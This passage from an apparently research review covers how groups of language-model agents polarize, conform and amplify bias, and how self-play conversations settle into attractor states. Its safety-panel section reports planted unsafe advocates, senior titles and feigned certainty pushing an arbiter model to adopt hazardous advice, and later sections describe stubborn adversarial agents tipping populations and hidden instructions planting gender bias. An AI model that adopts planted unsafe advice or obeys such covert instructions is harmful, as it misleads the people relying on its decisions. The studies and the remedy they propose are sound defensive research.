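Part of the split follows from the design, because the formula determines who hears whom. But an agent at +1 that only averaged what it heard would stay near +1, so something else must contribute to the move to the extremes. The reasons attached to the stances may help explain it. Ohagi made these reasons more emotional for the extreme stances, and in follow-up experiments, whether agents gave reasons strongly influenced the outcome.

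The convergence in the weaker chamber is more informative about the models. The stances started out balanced around zero, so the discussion had no initial lean to amplify, yet almost every trial of a given set-up ended at the same stance. Ohagi concludes that each model has a preferred position on each topic. That position changed with the language. Agents that debated the doctorate in English often ended up recommending it, while in Japanese they settled on neutral. But Ohagi did not ask the models for their views without peers, so the experiment can't show whether the discussion produced the final stance or only removed the assigned one. It is plausible that the discussion only removed the assigned stance, because agents often change an answer when they merely reconsider it.

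In other debates, agents have drifted toward agreement, whatever the position. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Cau and colleagues in which agents with identical profiles debated over several rounds and converged on agreement. Cau and colleagues attributed this to agents accepting claims more readily than they reject them, not to flattery. If so, the wording of the question would matter a great deal, because agents would drift toward "yes" on both a proposal and its opposite.

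### Bias in chains and panels of agents

Many practical systems pass work from one agent to the next instead of having them discuss it. Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, tested whether a slight preference for one person over another grows along such a chain. They adapted the 70 scenarios of Discrim-Eval, Anthropic's test for discrimination. For each scenario, they picked three candidates who differed in age, gender and race, and asked for a probability for each. Four copies of one model answered in sequence, each after reading the reasoning of all the copies before it.

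Li and colleagues use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all three candidates get the same probability and 1 when one candidate gets everything. With three options, their formula equals the highest probability minus the lowest. If the first agent answers 60%, 20% and 20% and the second answers 70%, 20% and 10%, the coefficient rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Li and colleagues divide each agent's average coefficient by the first agent's, so in this example the second agent would have a relative value of 1.5.

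The relative value rose along the chain across the eight models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. It still rose when the agents had different professions or separate functions. An agent assigned to reflect on the earlier answers lowered the value for some models, but the value rose again at the next agent. It also rose in more complex layouts, in which several agents feed into one another. Adding a neutral, factual text to the input made the value rise faster.

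A relative value can exaggerate a shift, since a rise from 0.02 to 0.06 counts as a tripling although both answers are close to neutral. The baseline is also a single short answer, so longer reasoning by one agent might strengthen the preference as much as group discussion does. The coefficient measures how lopsided an answer is, but not whom it favours. Li and colleagues do report consistent preferences for some groups, including younger people and women.

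Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, found a more mixed picture with newer models. Their agents predicted whether school students would pass or fail, a task that does have a right answer. Some agents received a hidden instruction to favour one gender in borderline cases. Wu and colleagues compared predicted failure rates with and without the instruction:

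bias = (fall in the favoured group's failure rate) + (rise in the other group's failure rate)

If the instruction cut the predicted failure rate for girls from 30% to 20% and raised it for boys from 30% to 35%, the bias would be 0.15.

They tested a single predicting agent, a pair in which another agent first explained patterns in the data, and a panel that added an ordinary statistical predictor and a judge. When the statistical predictor and the predicting agent agreed, the panel used their prediction. Otherwise, the judge decided. The table shows the bias in favour of girls on the mathematics data. The fourth column gives the sum of the effects of instructing the panel's three language-model agents one at a time, and the last column gives the effect of instructing all three together.

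| Model | Single agent | Pair, both instructed | Panel, separate effects added | Panel, all instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.088 | 0.132 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| Gemini-3 | 0.387 | 0.497 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.290 | 0.161 | 0.128 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3.6+ | 0.296 | 0.226 | 0.194 | 0.143 |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that instructing all the agents produces more bias than the sum of the separate effects. In the panel this holds for Gemini-3, where the combined effect is almost double the sum, and for GPT-5.4, where the difference is small. For the other three models the combined effect is smaller than the sum. Going from a single instructed agent to an instructed pair also raised the bias for Gemini-3 and GPT-5.4 and lowered it for the rest. The reported margins are roughly 0.02 to 0.08, so only some of these differences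 are clear.

GPT-5.4 was the most resistant model. Its bias stayed within 0.01 of zero whenever the instruction favoured boys, but reached 0.165 in one condition that favoured girls. The statistical predictor strongly limited the language models' bias. When only the predicting agent had the instruction, the panel showed 74% less bias than the pair, averaged over the five models. The predictor limited bias less when the judge had the instruction too.

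Both studies examine how a system of agents affects an initial preference. In Li and colleagues' chains, the preference came from the model and grew with no evidence to oppose it. In Wu and colleagues' systems, the agents could base their predictions on student records, and adding agents often diluted the planted preference. The studies also used different models, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

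### A safety panel with an unsafe majority

Planted positions can have much larger effects when the final decision depends on reading the discussion. In *When Debate Amplifies Risk* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), five agents debated questions for which a web search had returned both safe and hazardous advice. Each agent formed a position from its share of the evidence, challenged the others, and then gave a final recommendation. A separate model, the arbiter, read the question, the evidence and the whole debate, and chose between a safe answer, a refusal and the unsafe advice.

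Mao and colleagues ran 100 cases under seven conditions. The question and the full set of evidence stayed the same across conditions, while the agents' roles changed. In the neutral condition, the evidence was balanced across five agents of equal status. Other conditions had one or three of the five argue for the unsafe advice, gave an unsafe advocate a senior job title, or told unsafe advocates to sound certain while the others hedged. They tested DeepSeek's chat model, Qwen-Plus, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o.

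Models reliably rejected the unsafe advice when they judged the evidence alone and in neutral debates. Under social pressure, the rate at which the arbiter adopted the advice rose from 0.0% to as much as 100.0%. This resembles the collapse that Ko and colleagues saw when three of five peers defended a wrong answer.

The result shows how strongly a slanted discussion can sway the agent that reads it. It doesn't show that agents would talk one another into unsafe advice on their own, because the unsafe advocates had instructions to argue for it. The majority condition also increases both the number of unsafe advocates and the amount of argument they produce. With three advocates speaking in each of three phases, nine of the fifteen messages came from the unsafe side, compared with three when there was one advocate. Either change might have swayed the arbiter. The job-title condition tests status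 more directly.

Mao and colleagues propose a remedy that protects the arbiter's solo answer. The arbiter commits to a decision from the evidence before it sees the debate, then reads a version of the debate without names, titles or claims of certainty. It may overturn its first decision only if the debate turns up safe evidence that it had not considered. This kept unsafe adoption at or below 2.0% in every condition and for every model, without making the arbiter refuse more often. The remedy works because the solo answers were good to begin with, so an arbiter whose first decision was unsafe would have a harder time learning from its panel.

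### What predicts the direction

The other agents' positions are the best single predictor of an agent's new stance. When Ohagi modelled each agent's new stance from its old one and the average of the stances it had just heard, both contributed, and for GPT-3.5 in Japanese the peers' average dominated. Simply averaging the starting ratings, ignoring the topic and the arguments, would also have predicted the results of Liu and colleagues' runs well. This forecast fails for the moral dilemmas, where copies of one model started close together and their ratings still shifted.

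The initial lean predicts which way most human groups shift, but it is a poor predictor for agents. The moral-dilemma groups shifted against their initial lean, and Liu and colleagues' groups did not shift. Li and colleagues' chains come closest to the human pattern, since their answers started with a slight preference and became more lopsided.

The choice of model often matters more than the lean. With the same instruction and data, a single agent's bias was more than four times as large for Gemini-3 as for GPT-5.4. Discussion made Qwen3 groups more accepting of harm caused by action, but it made Qwen2.5 groups less accepting. A result for one model is therefore weak evidence about another, even one from the same developer.

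Personas can reverse the direction as well. In Bin Tareaf's simulated networks of a hundred agents, making agents more open to new ideas increased polarization when they were also disagreeable and reduced it when they were agreeable. Small differences in wording also have an effect. In Liu and colleagues' test, one profile wording, written to mean the same as the others, gave an average shift of −0.44, compared with −0.09 across all wordings. An experimenter who used only that wording would have reported that discussion makes agents more moderate.

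## Large populations, conformity and group size

Small groups of agents shift in directions that are hard to forecast, but an agent's next answer usually depends a lot on where its peers stand. Researchers who study larger populations have tried to express that dependence as an equation. They measure how one agent responds to each possible state of the population, then calculate where the population will settle. This matters for judging single models because a population can settle on the opinion that its model is less likely to choose on its own.

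### One agent facing a crowd

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) measured conformity in nine models, using 100 pairs of opposed opinions. Most pairs were political, such as "gun control" and "gun rights", and a few were trivial, such as "cats" and "dogs". In the main experiments, 50 agents running the same model each held one of the two opinions. At every step the software picked one agent at random, showed it a shuffled list of the other agents and their opinions, and told it to reply with the opinion it wanted to support. Agents kept no memory, did not see their own earlier opinion, and did not exchange reasons.

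One number describes the state of the group:

m = (N_A − N_B) / N

Here N_A and N_B are the numbers of agents supporting opinions A and B, and N is the total. If 40 of 50 agents support A, m is 0.6. An even split gives 0, and unanimous support for B gives −1. For almost every model and pair, the probability that an agent picks A followed the same curve:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The function tanh is S-shaped and runs from −1 to +1, so P runs from 0 to 1. Physicists use the same formula in the Curie-Weiss model of magnets, where each atom tends to line up with the average of the others and with any outside field.

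The bias h is the model's own lean in this setting. An agent is equally likely to pick either opinion when m equals −h, so with h = 0.2, a 60% majority for B cancels the lean toward A. The majority force β determines how steeply the agent responds to its peers. At β = 0 it picks at random regardless of their opinions, and at high β it nearly always follows any majority large enough to outweigh the bias.

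### How a group can lock against its model's lean

Suppose the model leans toward A, so h is positive. If every agent responds to a group at m, the replies have an average of 2P(m) − 1, which equals tanh[β(m + h)]. The group stops drifting when the replies reproduce the state they respond to:

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

This equation always has a solution with most agents on A. When β is above 1 and h is small, it has two more, both with a majority for B. The one with the larger B majority is stable, because the group soon returns to it if a few agents switch sides. The other is a tipping point, from which the group drifts to either the A majority or the stable B majority.

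Raising h brings the two B solutions closer together until they merge and disappear. At that point the curve tanh[β(m + h)] only just touches the line m, so its slope is 1. The slope at a solution is β(1 − m²), and setting this to 1 gives m = −√(1 − 1/β). Rearranging the equation above gives h = artanh(m)/β − m, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Substituting that value of m yields the boundary:

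h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β)) / β

If the bias is smaller than h_c in either direction, a group can stay locked in a majority against its model's lean. The threshold h_c is about 0.14 for β = 1.5 and 0.43 for β = 3, so models that follow majorities more closely can get stuck against stronger leans. In a finite group, random fluctuations will eventually break the lock, but this can take an extremely long time.

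### A worked illustration

In an invented model with β = 2 and h = 0.2, a lock is possible because h is below the boundary of about 0.27 for that β. The table lists the even split and the three solutions of the equation.

| State of the group | m | Chance that the next agent picks A |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly split | 0 | 69% |
| Settled on A | 0.98 | 99% |
| Tipping point | −0.43 | 28% |
| Locked on B | −0.87 | 6% |

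A group of 50 usually settles on B if it starts with well over 36 supporters of B, and on A if it starts with well under 36. Near 36, the outcome depends on chance.

The model picks A 69% of the time when its peers are evenly split, but in the locked group about 94% of its replies are B, so an observer who reads only that group would naturally infer that the model strongly favours B. Reading more of the group's replies would make the observer more confident in this mistake, since every reply responds to the same majority. The lock is also hard to detect from the replies, because a model that leaned toward B as strongly as this one leans toward A would settle at 99% B. In a group of 50, the observer would have to distinguish about three dissenters from one or none.

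The 69% is not a solo baseline, though, because every prompt that De Marzo and colleagues describe lists peers. This means h measures how a model leans when its peers are divided, and the model might answer differently with no peers listed. These prompts therefore don't test their claim that agents in a locked group still behave in an aligned way when asked alone. A prompt without the list would have tested it.

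### Which opinions locked

Whether a group locks depends on both the model and the question. Groups of Gemma 3 27B agents did lock on "gender self-identification" against "biological sex classification". From an even split, they always moved toward gender self-identification. When 45 of the 50 agents started on the other side, almost every run stayed there, and with smaller starting majorities some runs ended on each side. Gemma groups did not lock on "renewable energy" against "fossil fuels", because they always ended up favoring renewable energy, however few agents supported it at the start. Llama 3.1 8B groups did not lock on the gender pair.

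De Marzo and colleagues calculated the share of pairs whose β and h fall inside the boundary. The share was over 60% for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reasoning turned off, and about 30% for GPT-5 mini with reasoning set to the minimum. The last two are small models, and the figures may not hold for models that reason before they answer. To check the boundary, the researchers ran 20 random pairs per model, starting with 95% of agents on the side the model leaned against. The boundary correctly separated the pairs that stayed there from those that moved back toward the side it favored.

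These shares measure how many pairs could lock, not how often groups would. In the examples De Marzo and colleagues detail, groups that started evenly split moved to the model's usual choice, so a lock needed a large opposing majority at the start or a push from outside. The shares also depend somewhat on the prompt. Across five wordings, the curve kept its shape, but β and h changed enough that some pairs could cross the boundary.

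The outside push came from stubborn agents that never changed their opinion. When 35 of them joined 50 ordinary Gemma agents and then left, the ordinary agents kept the opinion the stubborn ones had promoted. On the energy question, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. De Marzo and colleagues warn that in some cases adversarial agents can tip a population when they make up less than 10% of it. In the invented example, their equations imply that about 20 stubborn agents would be needed to move a group of 50 from A to B, against the model's own lean, but only two or three to move it back.

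Two other studies of stubborn agents reached different results. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar lock for a shared belief. Spreading the belief took a large share of permanent believers, but once every agent had adopted it, adoption stayed complete after the permanent believers were gone. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), stubborn agents made up 10% of the population and moved its average opinion by at most 0.15. Their main effect was to prevent agreement. The share of runs that reached consensus fell from 100% to 0% for Llama and to 83.3% for Gemma-4B. The lack of a takeover at 10% is consistent with the tanh equation in the worked example, but the equation would not predict this fragmentation.

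### Group size in a coordination game

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied a naming game in which agents met only in pairs, whereas De Marzo's agents saw the whole group at once. At each step, two random agents each picked one of two words at the same time. Both gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent then saw its partner's word and remembered its last five meetings. The prompt did not mention a wider population, yet nearly every population ended up using a single word.

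Flint and colleagues simulated populations without querying a model at every step. An agent that remembers up to five meetings has 1,365 possible memory states. For each state, they recorded the probability that each of four models (GPT-4o, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 and Qwen's QwQ-32B) would produce each word, then drew from those probabilities to run the simulations. The results closely matched runs in which the models answered directly, so the population's behavior followed from what one model would do in each memory state. The solo baseline here is the state with an empty memory, which alone was a poor guide to the outcome.

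In populations of 24 agents, interaction strengthened, created or reversed the models' initial preferences. With "American" and "Mexican", GPT-4o and Llama agents favoured "Mexican" before any meeting, and their populations settled on it more often than that preference alone implied. With "White" and "African", the agents started out neutral, but the populations mostly settled on "African". With "straight" and "gay", the agents initially favoured "straight", but the populations mostly settled on "gay". With "her" and "his", all four models had nearly the same initial preference, but Qwen and Phi populations converged on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations converged on "his".

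A population can become biased even if its agents have no bias before they interact. Suppose an agent that said "White" and heard "African" switches words 60% of the time, while an agent that said "African" and heard "White" switches only 40% of the time. After each mismatch, both agents have a 60% chance of saying "African" next, so the population drifts toward that word. Agents with no history are equally likely to say either word, so testing only them would not reveal the bias.

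Larger populations made the drift more reliable. The table shows how often GPT-4o populations settled on "African".

| Number of agents | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few chance early matches can settle the outcome in a small population, but in a large one chance averages out and the steady drift determines the result. Simple majority-taking cannot explain the rise, since the majority of any number of neutral answers would favour "African" only half the time.

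The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents for Llama on "short" and "tall" to around 10,000 for Qwen on "Black" and "White". Llama's reversal on "straight" and "gay" appeared only with six or more agents. Large Llama populations did not always settle on one word for "old" and "young" or for "less" and "more". When Flint and colleagues had agents add short justifications for their choices, bias still arose from neutral agents and still grew with population size. Whether talk can reverse a preference remains untested.

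### Whether larger groups conform more

De Marzo and Castellano (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, found that the majority force weakens as a group grows. Beyond a critical size, agents could no longer coordinate on an arbitrary choice. That size grew exponentially with a model's language ability, and for the best models it exceeded the typical size of informal human groups. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) also cites this weakening as established for groups in which every agent can interact with every other.

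In later measurements from 2026, De Marzo and colleagues varied the group from 20 to 500 agents. As groups grew, β stayed about the same or rose slightly, and the bias shrank. A higher β and a smaller bias would both make locks slightly easier in larger groups. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* found no trend with group size. Its GPT-4o-mini agents conformed in 55% to 65% of cases in groups of 10, 20, 30 and 40. But its prompt gave most agents a private objection and told them to share their thoughts "while fitting in", and that instruction could keep conformity steady at any size.

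Perhaps a slim majority is hard to detect in a long list, while a strong one is easy to detect at any length. That would reconcile these results, because a very large group might then fail to agree from a nearly even start but keep a strong majority once it had one. The models' age may also matter, since De Marzo and Castellano used models from 2024 or earlier.

### Randomness and mixed groups

The groups that debate a decision in practical systems usually have only three to ten members, and Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, adapted the magnet equation to them. Leaving out a small random term, and for choices with no right answer, her version is:

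m in the next round = tanh[(λzm + b) / T]

Here λ is how strongly an agent conforms, z is the number of peers it sees, b is its own bias, and T is the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. According to the equation, a weak bias can become a group norm once λz/T exceeds about 1.

This is the formula of De Marzo and colleagues with β = λz/T and h = b/(λz). In Okawa's version, every extra peer adds to the pull, so β should rise in proportion to the number of peers. That would be roughly a 25-fold rise between 20 and 500 agents, but De Marzo and colleagues saw a slight rise at most. In large groups, agents seem to respond to the share of peers on each side, not the number. Okawa's equation may still suit the small debates she designed it for.

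In an experiment on investment advice, groups of GPT-4.1 Nano agents, which initially tended to favour US stocks, built portfolios over several rounds. At a temperature of 0.1, they reached a US-heavy consensus within one or two rounds, and their returns were lower. At 0.8 or 1.4, the initial bias had much less effect. The pattern was similar when GPT-3.5 agents judged answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. At low temperature, they reached a consensus in favour of GPT-3.5's answers.

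Some of this effect would occur without a group, because lowering the temperature makes a model choose its likeliest word more often. An agent that picks one of two words 55% of the time at a temperature of 1 picks it about 88% of the time at 0.1. Okawa's estimates suggest that this matters. On a task of assigning jobs to "Jane" or "John", the GPT models' estimated conformity was below zero, yet groups of GPT-4.1 Nano agents still became nearly unanimous at low temperature, so conformity can hardly be the cause there. The solo baseline for a group has to use the group's temperature, or the comparison will mistake an effect of temperature for an effect of interaction.

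Mixing models weakened the effect. Okawa compared groups of three copies of one model (GPT-4.1, Llama 405B or DeepSeek) with groups that combined different models. Across a range of planted biases, the final m ran from −0.7 to 0.5 in the single-model groups and from −0.5 to 0.2 in the mixed ones. Mixing agents with different temperatures also reduced bias and improved performance on the investment and judging tasks. The other population experiments described so far used copies of one model, so they probably overstate how easily a mixed forum would lock.

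### Networks of a thousand agents

In *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025) let agents argue in words and choose whom to talk to. Each main simulation had 1,000 agents running GPT-3.5 and covered one issue: party allegiance, gun control or an abortion ban. Each agent started with an assigned position on a five-step scale from left to right, and 40% started neutral. In every round, an agent wrote reasons for its position, decided whether to talk to a contact or a stranger, and wrote a message to persuade that agent. It then updated its position after reading what its contacts had sent.

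The share of neutral agents fell to 22.5% on party allegiance, 5.1% on abortion and 0.4% on gun control. The other agents formed a larger left camp and a smaller right one. By the end, between 48.5% and 88.3% of exchanges took place inside a camp. When Piao and colleagues replaced the agents' chosen contacts with a random or fixed network, the whole population ended up in one camp. Ohagi found a similar contrast on a smaller scale between stronger and weaker echo chambers.

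To find out where the left lean came from, Piao and colleagues paired agents that held the same position and let them exchange messages once. Some right-leaning agents switched to the left, but no left-leaning agents switched to the right. One agent assigned a neutral position wrote that it strongly supported the Democratic Party. This test comes close to a no-peer control, because neither partner had a reason to argue for a change, yet some agents still abandoned their assigned positions in favour of the model's default.

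Piao and colleagues then told agents to check their messages and opinions against their assigned position and rewrite any that did not match. The check reduced the drift by 9.4% to 52.2% and made the two camps about equal in size, but the population still split. They conclude that interaction, not the model's bias, caused the split. That is the best reading of the evidence for the two camps, but it is less convincing for the collapse of the neutral group. An agent told to persuade others to have no opinion has an awkward task, and a lone agent that had to restate and defend its neutrality every round might also drift from it.

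Personas also affect whether such networks reach agreement. In Bin Tareaf's hundred-agent societies, highly agreeable agents converged, while highly neurotic ones kept two stable camps for the whole simulation. Researchers disagree about whether the shape of the network affects the outcome. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* reports that connectedness explains almost none of the variation in where a population ends up, while *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), a study of the naming game, reports that shape does have an effect. Piao's result may help explain the difference, since agents that choose like-minded contacts may split a population even if the shape of a fixed network has little effect.

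### Forced choices and the meaning of "misaligned"

In the experiments of De Marzo and colleagues and of Flint and colleagues, a population's m can rise from 0.2 to 0.98 without any agent holding a stronger view than before. These results show conformity and convergence, and they provide little evidence about group polarization or escalation. The prompts also left almost no room for argument, which is one of the main sources of polarization in people.

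The opinion questions had no right answer, which probably made the agents easier to sway. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), the six models that solved the test tasks most reliably gave in to a unanimous wrong group 10.4% of the time, compared with 32% for the people in Asch's experiments. Each model conformed most on the tasks it found hardest. The finding that 60% of opinion pairs were at risk therefore doesn't mean that a group could lock onto a false answer on 60% of factual questions.

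Group behaviour also depends on what each agent can see. In the De Marzo experiments, every agent got a complete and accurate list of the others' opinions. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) shows that when all agents react to one population-wide signal, a simple formula can stand in for each agent, and its error shrinks as the population grows. When agents see only their own neighbourhood, the error can persist or increase. On a forum, an agent sees whatever the feed shows it. De Marzo and colleagues point out that a minority that posts more than others can therefore look like a majority and tip the population.

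De Marzo and colleagues use "misaligned" narrowly, for a group that settles against the opinion it would normally reach from an even start. A group stuck on "dogs" counts as misaligned if its model leans toward "cats". A group would also count if it settled against an objectionable opinion that its model usually favors. Flint and colleagues state that their version of the term does not directly correspond to misalignment with human values. De Marzo and colleagues still conclude that populations need their own safety evaluation, but their agents could reply only with one of two short labels, so none wrote anything hostile.

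The method could be extended to tone by showing one agent many versions of a thread, with anything from none to all of the posts hostile, and recording how often its reply is hostile. The resulting curve would give a β and an h for hostility. A model with a clear lean toward civility could still write hostile posts in a hostile thread, just as the invented model above picks A only 6% of the time in a group locked on B.

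## End states of long conversations between two models

Agents that talk freely for dozens of turns can become dramatic, and the best-documented drift of this kind ended in mysticism, not hostility. Anthropic described it in May 2025 in the system card for its model Claude Opus 4, a document that reports the company's tests of the model. The researchers had two copies of Opus 4 talk to each other, a setup called self-play, and gave them little direction beyond a line such as "You have complete freedom".

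### From philosophy to silence

In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and moved on to spiritual and poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or blank messages. In one transcript, the copies started by comparing how they handle ambiguity and ended by exchanging the word "Namaste" and stage directions about stillness. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor state is a style or topic that a given model's long conversations repeatedly settle into.

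Anthropic counted the words in 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long. "Consciousness" appeared in every one, on average 96 times, and "eternal" appeared in all but one, on average 54 times. The emoji were spread much less evenly. A spiral emoji appeared in only 16.5% of the conversations, and one conversation contained 2,725 of them, about nine tenths of the total. That transcript shows the direction Opus 4 tends to take, but it is far more extreme than most of the others.

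When the two copies of Opus 4 could end the conversation at any point, they ended it after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically stopped before any mystical language appeared. The later stages are therefore mostly what Opus 4 writes when the software keeps prompting it for another message.

Opus 4 also entered the state within 50 turns in about 13% of Anthropic's automated alignment tests, even though these gave it specific tasks or roles, including harmful ones. In one test, an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous reward-seeking. Opus 4 began by laying out a network of darknet nodes and ended with Buddhist phrases. Anthropic said it had not intentionally trained the model to do this and had seen no other comparable state.

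### Later Claude models

Anthropic repeated the self-play test for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model it released only to a limited set of partners. It ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of seven models, telling the models in several different wordings that they could act freely. The figures in the table come from *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an outside summary of that part of the card. A dash means the summary gives no figure.

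| Model | Most common topic | Reported end state |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness, 72% | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness, 35% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | Bliss, 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself, 50% | Single emoji, 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity, 46% | Single emoji, 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | Single emoji, 66% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty, 50% | Loop about being unable to finish, 55% |

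Here "bliss" means affirmations in capital letters, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. According to the summary, that ending disappeared from the 4.5 generation onward. Most conversations between later models ended in exchanges of single emoji. Mythos Preview mostly stayed coherent but kept returning to the same points.

The two system cards are hard to compare directly. Opus 4 explored consciousness in nearly all of its conversations in the first test, but consciousness was the main topic in only about a third of its conversations in the second. The model was the same, so the difference presumably comes from the new instructions and from counting only one main topic per conversation. Trends across system cards can be misleading if the categories have changed.

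In a typical Mythos Preview conversation, one copy says it is uncertain about its own experience and asks for a reply that isn't rehearsed. The two often go on to write something together, such as a sonnet about recursion. They thank each other, as copies of Opus 4 did, then try to finish and discuss why they can't. The set-up may explain much of this loop, because two agents that must keep talking after saying goodbye have little left to discuss except why the conversation hasn't ended.

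### Which models become mystical

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, tested whether the mystical ending was unique to Claude. They ran five conversations for each of seven models. In each conversation, two copies of the model exchanged 60 messages under a prompt that invited them to explore any direction "that calls to you". Claude Sonnet 4.5 then assigned each transcript to one of six phases. The researchers counted the last two phases, "spiritual/meditative convergence" and "symbolic compression", as bliss. In symbolic compression, the prose shrinks to fragments and repetitions.

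Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached those phases within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. One pair of GPT-4.1 nano copies invented a myth about a "First Weaver" and ended by planning its layout as a PDF. A pair of Grok copies got stuck on a lawsuit over a flood and proposed the next court event to watch in message after message.

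The state therefore occurs in models from at least four developers, but only one of two Claude models of the same generation reached it, so a model's developer is a poor guide to how its conversations end.

The result for Sonnet 4.5 conflicts less than it seems to with the claim that bliss vanished with the 4.5 generation, because Anthropic's comparison did not include Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's category also required exuberance, so a quiet, meditative ending might not have qualified. Conversely, the "symbolic compression" phase could include some conversations that Anthropic would have classified as emoji. Lopez-Sola and colleagues knew that two agents ending a conversation with farewells can look like symbolic compression, and they relabelled transcripts that had not already spent some time in the later phases.

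The opening message also mattered. Under the standard prompt, all five DeepSeek conversations that opened with "Hello!" became mystical, but none of the three that opened with an arithmetic problem did. In physics, an attractor is a state that a system settles into from a range of starting points, and for DeepSeek's mystical state that range includes a greeting but apparently not an arithmetic problem.

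### Measuring where a conversation ends

A judge that sorts transcripts into phases can find only end states that someone has already described. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, used a measure that doesn't require describing them in advance. Two agents debated each of 20 topics, from the death penalty to Pokémon Go, for 20 turns. Their instructions gave one agent a belief in the case for and the other a belief in the case against, and a neutral message opened each debate. Some debates paired a model with itself, and others paired two different models. Most of the models were small, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

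Software converted each message into a list of 384 numbers, in such a way that messages with similar meanings lie close together. Ko and Geiping subtracted the average for each topic, so that what remained reflected the model and its role more than the subject. An agent's last message is its end point, and one model's end points on the 20 topics form a cloud. For a model A and the model B whose cloud lies nearest, they calculated a separation score:

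S(A) = (average squared distance between A's and B's end points) / (average squared distance of A's end points from their own centre)

The scores ran from 1.50 for Nemotron, a model from Nvidia, to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping read any score above 1 as a sign that a model has its own end region. But that bar is too low. The average squared distance from any point to A's cloud equals A's own spread plus the squared distance from that point to A's centre. The score can therefore be rewritten:

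S(A) = 1 + (average squared distance of B's end points from A's centre) / (A's own spread)

The score can't fall below 1 for any pair of models, and it would be about 2 if A and B drew their end points from the same cloud. Gemini Flash, Qwen 3.5 (2.39) and Claude Haiku (2.31) score above 2, GPT-4o mini is about level with it at 2.05, and the other four models score below it. For those four, the score doesn't settle whether the regions overlap, because a compact cloud can sit close to the centre of a scattered one and still differ from it in a consistent direction.

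A different test gives better evidence that models have their own end regions. Ko and Geiping used a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when each point lies nearer to its own group than to any other. Grouping the end points by model gave only 0.066, so the regions are loose, but when they shuffled the model labels 1,000 times, the score was almost never that high (p < 0.001). Grouping by topic gave a slightly negative score, as expected, because they had subtracted each topic's average.

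Ko and Geiping also ran two controls. In one, both agents were neutral "discussants" with no side to defend, and the conversations still separated by model, so the regions do not come from the adversarial roles. In the other, they repeated selected debates with three random seeds (the numbers that determine a model's random choices), and the repeats ended in comparable regions. They present both results as plots. The broad pattern also held under a different method of converting text into numbers.

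These regions are much less specific than the ending of the Opus 4 conversations. For five of the eight models, conversations on different topics lay further apart at the last turn than at the first. The recurring feature was a manner of speaking. In debates on medical marijuana, two copies of GPT-4o mini ended by praising each other's commitment. In debates on violent video games, Nemotron produced manifesto-like slogans and repeated them word for word.

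### Unequal pull between models

When two different models talked, each usually moved part of the way toward the other's self-play end point. Ko and Geiping measured the pull on A as

α = (movement of A's end point in the direction of B's self-play end point) / (distance between the two self-play end points)

An α of 0.3 means A covered 30% of that distance. Claude Haiku moved least, averaging 0.27. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67, but its only partner was GPT-4o mini, so this is weak evidence that it is malleable in general.

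The partner's α minus Haiku's α is positive when Haiku influenced its partner more than its partner influenced Haiku. The last column shows how much closer together the two agents ended than their self-play end points were.

| Haiku's partner | Difference in pull | 95% interval | Ended closer by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 0.54 | 0.43 to 0.64 | 4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.51 | 0.45 to 0.57 | 32% |
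| Gemini Flash | 0.48 | 0.37 to 0.60 | 37% |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.26 | 0.14 to 0.40 | 2% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.04 | −0.09 to 0.18 | 27% |

Haiku clearly influenced the end points more than four of its partners did, while Haiku and Qwen 3.5 had about equal influence. Nemotron moved toward Haiku's region but ended hardly any closer to Haiku, because the end points also shifted in other directions. These sideways shifts averaged 0.82 of the distance between the self-play end points. Most of that is ordinary, since variation between topics within self-play alone would give 0.75. Mixing two models mostly blended their habits and added little new behavior.

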